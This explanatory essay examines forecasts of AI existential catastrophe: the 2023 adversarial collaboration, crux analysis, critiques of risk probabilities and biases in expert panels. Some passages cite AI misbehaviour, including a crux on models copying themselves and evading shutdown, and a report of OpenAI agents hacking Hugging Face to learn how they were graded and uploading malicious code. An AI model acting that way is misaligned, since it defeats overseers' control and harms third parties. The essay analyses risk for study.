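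For the other side, the organisers wanted 11 people who would put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Because the organisers chose both groups for their opinions, the medians don't represent experts or forecasters in general.

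The target question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

For eight weeks the participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. On the call, they summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that might change them. The sceptics had extra reading on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

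| Group | Median at the start (range) | Median at the end (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% (0.0000001% to 3%) | 0.12% (0.0001% to 2%) |
| Concerned | 25% (4% to 65%) | 20% (2.4% to 55%) |

Some of this small movement was unrelated to the project. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The project had no comparison group of similar people who only followed the news, so we can't tell how much difference the discussions made.

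"Belief updating in AI-risk debates", a peer-reviewed account, appeared in the December 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the deadlock. The groups might not have engaged with or understood each other's arguments, they might expect different things to happen by 2030, they might expect different things further ahead, or their disagreement might go well beyond AI.

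### Did the two groups understand each other?

At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists matched well. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case for worry rests on theory with few real examples. The concerned participants named the same points when they summarised the sceptics' view. The sceptics, in turn, could explain why alignment may be hard and why competition might make AI companies careless.

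A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's case left out its first argument, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right. That is a large omission, because much of the case starts there. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence that misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right.

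Arguments about AI risk can shift the views of people who haven't heard them before. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event that March. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, 89 people gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies went largely unchecked. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

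| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level (by their own description) | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The speaker co-wrote the study, the audience chose to come, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the talk. But as in the 2023 result, people who already knew the arguments seldom changed their views when they heard them again. The people who had heard little about the arguments before also gained the most confidence in their estimates, after about an hour of hearing mainly one side's advocate. A decision maker therefore shouldn't take the fact that people moved towards a view as a sign that it is correct.

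### Similar fears on different timetables

Both groups in the 2023 project expected AI to outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

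The sceptics had several reasons for expecting such a long delay. Some important tasks might still need people, as happened for years with self-driving cars, and robots might lag far behind software. People might also decide not to use what they had built. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that someone would develop powerful AI by 2100 but that it wouldn't be widely used, compared with 4% from the concerned group.

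The organisers then asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years. These were extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10. (The figures are medians, so the columns don't add up exactly.)

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
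| At any time by 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The two groups' estimates, 30% and 40%, are strikingly close, but this agreement is of limited use. It comes partly from widening the question to include harms on which the groups had never been far apart. For example, the sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that people's misuse of AI would badly reduce well-being by 2100. Nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead. Timing also matters a great deal to a government deciding what to do now, because a danger that arrives after 2200 leaves generations to prepare.

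The groups disagreed most about whether an AI would deliberately cause extinction without any person intending it. The concerned group put the chance of this by 2100 at 12% and the sceptics put it at 0.02%, a ratio of 600. For people using AI to cause extinction on purpose, the estimates were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 17. So most of the disagreement is about what goals AI systems will have and whether people can control them. Both groups agree that dangerous goals are possible, but the sceptics saw no strong reason to think them more likely than harmless ones. The concerned group argued that almost any ambitious goal gives an AI a reason to gather resources and remove obstacles, including people.

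### Disagreements that go beyond AI

One concerned participant, whom the organisers call Teshi, described how the two groups reason from opposite defaults. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, and multiply their probabilities. The concerned group does the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If each list has five items, each with a 50% chance, the sceptics get a risk of 0.5⁵, or about 3%, while the concerned group gets a 3% chance of survival and so a risk of about 97%. Two people could give every step a 50% chance and still reach opposite extremes, depending on which list they think is right.

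The groups also trusted different evidence. The sceptics doubted long theoretical arguments and started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought history offers little guidance about machines more capable than people, except perhaps that large animals on most continents died out after humans arrived.

Rosenberg and colleagues see this as a difference in worldview, but some readers of the institute's summary weren't convinced. One argued that it counts as a worldview only if the concerned group also trusts long arguments on other subjects. If its members make an exception for AI, they may just be attached to the conclusion. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to offer a theory of why, whatever kind of argument they prefer. The first reader agreed but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good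 the excuse for making them. A survey could test whether the concerned group makes an exception for AI by asking both groups about another subject where theory and precedent conflict.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, classifies the two sides' premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. The distinction is useful for adversarial collaboration because an event can settle a factual premise fairly directly. An event is much less likely to settle a causal premise, such as whether an AI trained on human writing will pick up human values, because both sides can usually fit the same event into their own causal explanation.

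### What a crux is worth

If the groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, their views should come together as those years pass. To find questions that would bring this about, the project looked for cruxes, which are questions that resolve soon and whose answers would change someone's view of the target question. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas. Participants spent around ten minutes each on 33 of them and around an hour each on four. They estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it was. The organisers calculated what each person's probability of catastrophe would have to be if the answer was no.

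A good crux has to be uncertain, and its answer has to matter. Suppose Ana puts the target question at 10%. She thinks a crux has a 20% chance of a yes, which would move her to 30%, while a no would move her to 5%. Her answers are consistent, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The value of information is how much she expects to move. In its simplest form, it is the average squared change:

0.2 × (0.30 − 0.10)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.10)² = 0.008 + 0.002 = 0.010

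This 0.010 is also how much Ana expects the answer to improve her Brier score on the target question. For comparison, suppose a perfect oracle could tell her whether the catastrophe will happen. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the oracle would move her forecast to 100% and a 90% chance that it would move it to zero, so the expected squared change is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. The expected change from resolving the crux is 11% as large.

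Rosenberg and colleagues use logarithms instead of squares, because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Let p be Ana's present probability, c the chance of a yes, and p₁ and p₀ her probabilities after a yes and a no. Then

VOI = c × K(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × K(p₀, p)

where K(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the expected penalty for stating a probability of y when the right probability is x, if forecasts are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happens. On this measure, Ana's crux is worth 0.044 and the oracle 0.325, so the crux is worth 14% as much as the oracle.

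The value of discrimination measures how much an answer should narrow the gap between two people. If their forecasts are a and b, the gap is

D(a, b) = K(a, b) + K(b, a)

and the value of discrimination is the present gap minus the expected gap once the answer is in:

VOD = D(a, b) − [m × D(a₁, b₁) + (1 − m) × D(a₀, b₀)]

Here m is a compromise between the two people's chances of a yes (the geometric mean of their odds). A negative result means the answer should push them further apart.

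### The question most likely to narrow the gap

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. In 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, this question was expected to narrow the gap more than any other resolving by 2030.

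The table shows the pair in the middle of the ranking for this question, under the names the organisers gave them:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, present estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Catastrophe, after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

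With the compromise 22.2% chance of a yes, the answer should remove 5.35% of the disagreement on average, on the logarithmic measure. Rosenberg and colleagues put this at 1.2 points of the 22.7-percentage-point gap. Averaging the last two gaps in the table directly gives a reduction of only 1.0 point, or 4.6%, because a percentage of a logarithmic gap isn't the same as that percentage of a gap in percentage points. By either calculation, the answer would remove roughly a twentieth of the disagreement.

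A yes answer would widen the gap between Blake and Yael. All the expected narrowing comes from a no answer, which would make Yael less worried.

A person's possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must average out to their present one, which limits what any crux can do. Even an open-minded sceptic at 0.12% can't expect to be persuaded, because they can assign at most a 0.6% chance to ever reaching 20% (0.6% of 20% is 0.12%). A concerned person at 20% can consistently assign as much as an 80% chance to ending up at 0.12%, so they may well expect to become less worried if nothing happens.

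Some questions would probably widen the disagreement between the groups. One was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that they had halved their estimates of the risk. A yes would lower the median concerned participant's estimate to 6% but leave the median sceptic's unchanged. Both groups think a no is more likely, and that would make the concerned group slightly more worried and widen the gap for the middle pair by about 10%.

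The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more in 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the sceptics would take such a shift as a sign that persuasive new evidence had turned up.

Learning the answers to several popular questions wouldn't change the median person's estimate of the risk in either group. These included whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require tests before companies release AI systems. Much faster growth mattered more, but participants disagreed about what it would mean. If world output grew by more than 15% in any year before 2070, ten of the 22 participants would be more worried, eight would be less worried and four wouldn't change their estimates. Some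 thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

All these figures depend on people knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened, and there are signs that they don't. Participants were asked twice how their estimates of the risk would change if two AI disasters of increasing size happened by 2030. When they had ten minutes to answer, the median concerned participant said the disasters would raise their estimate to 37%. When they had an hour, the median answer was 17%, below their starting estimate. Concerned participants also tended to say that particular policies wouldn't affect their estimates much, but three of them lowered their estimates during the project because of the political response to AI.

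### Finding better questions

The 2023 project asked the two camps to find cruxes together. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues instead interviewed 24 people separately, of whom 21 were experts on AI or existential risk and three were highly skilled generalist forecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would help to bring the human population below 5,000 by 2100, then named events that would substantially change that probability. Some events depended on earlier ones, so each person's answers formed a branching tree. The interviewers turned the answers into 75 questions whose outcomes could be checked.

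Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were. For comparison, the researchers used the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 interview questions in this test were more informative than any of those ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025).

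The best question was whether, by 2050, AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffectual. It was worth 6.3% as much as a perfect oracle, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the platforms. Another, worth 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take basic freedoms from large numbers of people by 2030, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's adults from voting in a national election.

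The platforms' questions were easy to beat because nobody had written them to be informative about extinction. All eight judges were also fairly sceptical about the risk. They preferred questions about concrete harm, while the experts also valued questions about whether anyone had managed to align an advanced AI. The method also takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews, with one or two questions from each.

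Even these questions are each worth only a few percent of an oracle, so a useful set would need many of them. If ten unrelated cruxes each removed 5% of the remaining disagreement, together they would remove about 40%. But cruxes about AI are rarely unrelated. A model that can copy itself and dodge a shutdown is probably also good at writing software, so learning about one ability would make news of the other less informative. The 2023 project didn't measure how people would react to several surprises at once, although that may well happen by 2030.

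### Where the cruxes stand in December 2026

One of the 2023 questions has, in substance, already come out as a yes. It asked whether an AI system would be responsible by 2030 for solving one of several famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize Problems, and OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The table compares it with three other questions whose prospects have become clearer:

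| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | Position now |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem by 2030 | 10% | 20% | Happened |
| In 2030, AI out-forecasts a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | Roughly level in mid-2026 |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates by 2030 | 20% | 3% | Looks unlikely |
| AI investment falls to a quarter of its 2021 level by 2030 | 12% | 5% | Looks unlikely |

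The sceptics gave the better forecast about mathematics. Their median had a Brier score of 0.64, against 0.81 for the concerned group's, so the concerned group was more surprised by AI's success. But neither group had expected the result to change its estimate of the danger much. The sceptics' median estimate was 0.12% if the answer was yes and 0.10% if it was no, while the concerned group's was 20% if yes and about 24% if no.

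The forecasting question can't resolve early because the contest has to take place in 2030. Ten professional forecasters and ten AI systems nearly tied in the summer of 2026, so the probabilities that the sceptics and the concerned group gave for a yes now look low. A yes would double the median sceptic's estimate of AI risk to 0.2% and move the concerned group's to 26%.

Of the five alignment researchers, Soares was still arguing in March 2026 that advanced AI threatens to kill everyone, and Paul Christiano warned in November of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Unless one of them changes his mind, the other three (Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would all have to halve their estimates. An investment collapse on that scale is hard to picture after OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion in combined annualised revenue in July.

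The most important question, about dangerous abilities, may be hard to settle cleanly. It requires an evaluator to find all three abilities, in the real world or a close simulation. METR's time horizons don't answer it, because a model could do well on long software tasks without being able to survive on its own. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post found the criteria confusing and very uneven in difficulty. The reader thought meeting one of them would take a team of human engineers if the model needed specialised hardware.

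The evaluators also set their own standard for what counts as effective. One sceptic, whom the organisers call James, warned that the answer might be "Yes, but only barely". The sceptics could then fairly say that this wasn't the event they had in mind when they promised to worry more. An organiser could reduce this problem by asking both groups to judge a few detailed imaginary test reports, some of them borderline, before a real one appears.

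Only a new survey of the same 22 people could show whether they have updated as they said they would, and the mathematics question could be used to check this now. The superforecasters on the LEAP panel came to expect faster AI progress during 2026, but the sceptics' most informative question was about superforecasters' estimates of the risk itself. The institute could ask superforecasters for those estimates every year instead of waiting until 2030.

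### Acting on cruxes before they resolve

The project gives a decision maker no basis for trusting one group's estimate over the other's. The sceptics' median barely moved, but that could reflect sound judgement or stubbornness, and the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% could reflect open-mindedness or weak convictions. The value of information doesn't help either, because it measures how much someone expects to learn. A person who is badly wrong but unsure can therefore score higher than one who is right and confident.

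By 2030, people can be scored on two things. The first is the accuracy of the probabilities they gave to the cruxes, though that accuracy may not carry over to their forecasts for 2100. The second is whether they changed their estimates as much as they had said they would. If a sceptic promised to go from 0.1% to 1% after a finding by METR, and then finds a reason to stay at 0.1%, others have a reason to doubt the original estimate. The same applies to a concerned person who is as worried as ever in 2031 despite no sign of dangerous abilities.

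A government can use the cruxes sooner by deciding in advance what it would do if the answer to one turned out to be yes. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%, if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown. The concerned group's median would stay at about 25%, though some members would be reassured that the evaluators had caught it in time. Officials could therefore prepare emergency measures for that finding without deciding which camp is right. Several sceptics might support this even at their own estimates. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", one wrote, and another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

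## Are probabilities of AI catastrophe worth weighting at all?

Both sides of the 2023 project treated the probability of catastrophe as worth arguing about, but some critics don't. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has himself suggested 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who state such probabilities are "really just making a wild guess" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). If the critics are right, there is little point in deciding whose estimate should count for more.

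### Three ways to justify a probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't use probabilities of AI catastrophe to restrict people's freedom, because a government owes those people a justification. They accept that people can put probabilities on unique events, and they don't mind academics or companies doing so. But they think a probability can be justified only by past frequencies, a reliable theory, or the forecaster's proven skill, and that none of these is available for AI catastrophe.

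Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by 20%. People have tried comparing extinction from AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps to estimate the chance that anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

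Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they can use the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate how often much larger ones occur. With data from nuclear tests, they can work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin farming worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of how much computing power a human-level system would need, but that estimate is based on guesses about the brain and doesn't help predict whether people could control the system.

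One reply is that researchers can now observe part of the path to catastrophe. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Other OpenAI agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. Researchers can count incidents like these, as astronomers count small asteroid impacts, and see whether they become more frequent or more serious. But nobody knows how much rarer AI incidents become as they get more serious, so researchers can't yet use the counts to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

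People have also tried to supply the missing theory. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) classifies the ways humanity might survive AI and uses them to roughly estimate the chance that it won't. This makes the assumptions easier to criticize, but someone still has to guess how likely each story is.

The guesses vary widely, both between forecasters and with the wording of the question. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave probabilities of extinction from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. When the organisers asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower. The version with odds apparently also listed examples of very rare events, which may explain part of the drop. A member of the institute's staff thought the effect would be smaller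 for experts and superforecasters, but the tournament didn't test this.

Rough estimates can still rank risks. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% from AI and 0.074% from nuclear war, while experts on each subject put it at 3% and 0.55%. The experts' figures are seven or eight times higher, but both groups rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. A government dividing a fixed budget between the two risks mainly needs that ratio. Other rankings are less stable. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, while the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 30 times that from nuclear war.

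### Can a record show skill at rare events?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record of forecasting elections gives no reason to trust someone's forecast of an event as different as AI catastrophe. They also argue that it is hard to tell, even from a long record, whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record can expose a forecaster who exaggerates small probabilities in the following way. Suppose Ana and Ben know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ana always reports the true figure. Ben does too, except that he reports 1% whenever the true figure is lower. If they forecast different events, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for us to be 95% sure that Ana would have the better Brier score, or about a hundred million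 with a logarithmic score.

That conclusion is too strong, because the huge numbers come from the design of the comparison. Ana and Ben differ only on the 1% of events that are very unlikely, and luck on all the other questions hides the difference. If they answer the same questions, that luck affects both scores equally and cancels out. By a rough calculation, about 100,000 questions are then enough with the Brier score. If every question concerns an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 are enough.

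A thousand questions is still too many for most people, but an AI system could answer them in a day. The events would have to be largely independent, such as bank failures in different countries and years. The results would show who forecasts rare events of that kind well, but the first part of the argument would still apply to any inference from bank failures to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to someone who says zero and turns out to be wrong, so a forecaster with only a vague range in mind has a reason to answer near the top of it. But a high answer isn't necessarily an exaggeration. If Ana thinks 0.01% and 2% are equally likely to be the right figure, her overall probability is about 1%, which is the number to use in a cost-benefit calculation.

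### Tetlock's and Taleb's groups on extreme events

A similar dispute began with COVID-19. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), by Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo, criticised single forecasts for quantities such as deaths in pandemics. These quantities are fat-tailed, meaning a few enormous cases can outweigh all the others. In a summary, Taleb (2020) wrote that such forecasts violate common sense and probability theory.

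In their 2022 reply, Tetlock and colleagues said that superforecasting was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that resolve soon, not to measure extreme risks. They see it as a complement to Taleb's work. Better forecasters can catch the same share of real threats with fewer false alarms. In their illustration, ordinary forecasters who catch 84% of threats raise a false alarm in 67% of harmless cases, while superforecasters who catch the same share do so in 50%. They leave the separate choice of how many false alarms to tolerate to policymakers.

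Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered that the probability of an event reveals little about the harm to expect from it. Let K be a number of deaths and Pₖ the chance that an event kills more than K people. The expected deaths from events above that threshold are

Gₖ = K × Pₖ + ∫ Pₓ dx, with x running from K to infinity

The first term counts K deaths for each such event, and the second adds the deaths beyond K. For a typical fat tail, Pₓ is proportional to x to the power −α, and the second term is then 1/(α − 1) times the first. If there is a 1% chance of an event that kills more than a million people, the first term is 10,000 deaths. The second is 20,000 if α is 1.5, 100,000 if α is 1.1, and infinite if α is 1 or less. Taleb and colleagues put α well below 1 for pandemics and wars. So two forecasts of 1% could be equally accurate even if the expected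 deaths differ greatly.

This point has less force for AI catastrophe as the 2022 tournament defined it. The threshold was the death of 10% of humanity, and deaths can't exceed 100%, so the expected toll is at most ten times the first term. For extinction, the number of deaths among people then alive is fixed, so only the probability is left to estimate.

The two groups also disagree about whether better probabilities help anyone. Taleb and colleagues ask what difference it would make to move the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if the chance of a pandemic had gone from 1% to 10%. Both examples are persuasive because the first change is small and the second is tenfold. AI experts and superforecasters differ eightfold on the probability of extinction, which is much closer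 to the pandemic example. But neither Taleb's group nor Tetlock's has shown that anyone can estimate such a probability well enough to close a gap of that size.

### Can a government act without a number?

Tetlock and colleagues argue that precaution also depends on probabilities, even when nobody states them. A government can't prepare for every disaster that someone imagines genetically modified crops or particle accelerators might cause, so it has to decide which are too unlikely to act on.

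Suppose a licensing rule would cost $20 billion and cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. The rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance is above 0.2%, since 0.1 × 0.2% × $100 trillion is $20 billion. Officials who reject the rule as too expensive are acting as if the chance were below 0.2%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the other numbers in the calculation are just as uncertain. They think restricting AI to a few companies could even raise the risk, because many systems would then share the same weaknesses. They also argue that, whatever the result of the calculation, a state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that help under a wide range of assumptions, such as early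 warning systems, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more research on risks.

A government can adopt most of that list without settling on a probability. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) found substantial agreement on policy priorities despite fundamental disagreement about AI's long-term path. But Narayanan and Kapoor also cautiously recommend policies that promote competition, including the open release of AI models. They acknowledge that these policies might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Anyone who accepts that trade-off must judge that such an AI is unlikely, or far enough away for governments to change course.

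Narayanan makes a similar judgement in slides about *AI as Normal Technology*, where he writes that on catastrophic risks "we have work to do but we're on track". A reader of the 2024 essay pointed out that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify restrictions, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to limit freedom, which is a defensible value judgement but doesn't reduce the risk.

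The choice of policy therefore depends on the dispute about what AI will become. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claim that people can keep AI safe through control without alignment.

### Who becomes an expert

Even if experts' probabilities contain useful information, the people who give them are not a random sample of people who have thought about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that this belief easily leads to thinking the change might be disastrous. They add that in the AI safety community, giving a high estimate has become a way to show commitment.

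A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that of 1,000 people who learn about AI risk, 800 put it at 1% and 200 put it at 20%. If one in ten of the worried people enters the field, compared with one in a hundred of the others, the field has 20 worried experts and 8 unworried ones. The median estimate is 1% in the original group but 20% among the experts, even though no one has learned anything new. If both kinds of expert are equally accurate on short-term questions, as the two camps in the tournament roughly were, weighting by accuracy leaves the median at 20%.

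The tournament's recruitment could easily have produced this kind of selection. Its organisers wrote to existential-risk groups, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people volunteered, and the organisers chose 80 for their expertise. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. One reader of the full report noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and suggested that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

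Selection might work the other way at AI companies, since someone who expects AI to kill everyone may refuse to help build it. But several people at the top of the industry have given high estimates. Dario Amodei has put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly" and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, said researchers at both are more worried in private than their public statements suggest. Some people evidently join because they are worried and hope to make AI safer, so the direction of the bias may differ between companies.

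None of this proves that the experts are wrong. People may also become worried because they studied the subject, and then their worry is evidence. Survey researchers could ask experts what they thought before they entered the field, which would help show whether the worry or the study came first. They could also invite a random sample from a fixed list, such as everyone who published at certain conferences, and check whether people who needed several reminders answered differently from those who replied at once.

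Months of discussion could have corrected for who took part, but participants complained that the tournament's discussions were shallow. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster, wrote that participants spread their efforts to persuade each other too thinly over 59 questions, with steeply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He found that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress as hype. Another participant complained that most of the worried camp had only a surface understanding of machine learning, and another said that only about a third of their team joined in at all. The 2023 project allowed much deeper discussion and still left the camps far apart, so shallow debate can't fully explain the deadlock.

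### How many opinions are there in a hundred?

A biology expert in the tournament admitted to going along with everyone else's predictions on the AI questions because they had nothing to add. Counting that forecast as a separate opinion would overstate the evidence. The same problem can arise when experts think for themselves but share a source of error.

Suppose each of n experts has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The variance of their average is

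σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

For independent experts r is zero, and the variance is σ²/n. The correlated panel is therefore only as good as a smaller independent panel of size

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3.

| Experts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
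| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If the errors of every pair of experts have the same correlation, r, the effective number of experts can't exceed 1/r, however many are added. No choice of weights can reduce the variance of the average below r × σ², because all the experts share that part of the error. Adding different kinds of experts helps much more than adding more of the same kind. With a correlation of 0.3, going from 10 experts to 1,000 raises the effective number from 2.7 to 3.3. Instead adding 10 experts from a second group, whose errors are unrelated to the first group's, raises it to 5.4.

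Experts on AI risk can share the same error for many reasons. They read the same few books and reports, so a flaw in one can affect hundreds of estimates. Colleagues at one company see the same confidential results and have the same financial interests. Friends hear the same arguments repeatedly and may find it awkward to disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor add that later forecasters could anchor on the tournament's published medians, and their answers would then look more certain only because they had started from the same numbers.

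Experts may agree because they are right, so agreement alone doesn't measure how dependent their forecasts are on one another. Their errors on resolved questions are a better guide. If individual experts' squared errors average 0.04 and the squared error of their average forecast is typically 0.016, averaging has cut the error to 40%, as it would for 2.5 independent experts. Some of the shared error is bad luck, since an outcome nobody could have foreseen surprises everyone at once. An organiser could allow for this by checking whether people who share an employer or a reading list make more similar errors on the same questions than people who don't.

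The experts' errors on the target question are unknown, but a survey could collect their forecasts before any discussion and ask each expert where they have worked, whom they discuss AI with, and which writings most influenced them. It could also give randomly chosen halves of the panel different briefings. If the two halves' forecasts then diverged, the organiser would know how much one shared document can shift a group.

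### Precise numbers and expert opinion

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection holds against precise numbers. Nobody can show that 3% is a better estimate of extinction risk than 2%, and weighting such estimates doesn't make their average more precise. They also cite work on why two identical probabilities can call for different decisions. An insurer's 3% rests on thousands of cases and leaves little room for reasonable disagreement, while an AI expert's 3% has no such record behind it and leaves more room for disagreement.

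A single probability also leaves out how people are expected to respond to the danger. A reader of the 2024 essay gave the example of an asteroid that humanity would certainly deflect. The chance of disaster is then close to zero, but only because of the deflection, so the low number is no reason to cancel it. An expert who puts AI risk at 1% may think AI is harmless, or may think it is very dangerous but governments will respond well, and these two views support opposite policies.

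The case against using expert opinion at all is much weaker, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't make it. They think skill at forecasting AI milestones is measurable and useful for policy, and they want forecasters to publish their evidence and methods. If they had to rely on estimates of catastrophe from either experts or superforecasters, they would choose the superforecasters'. That is a decision about weights, and they based it on research in other fields, before the tournament's scores showed that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more than the experts had.

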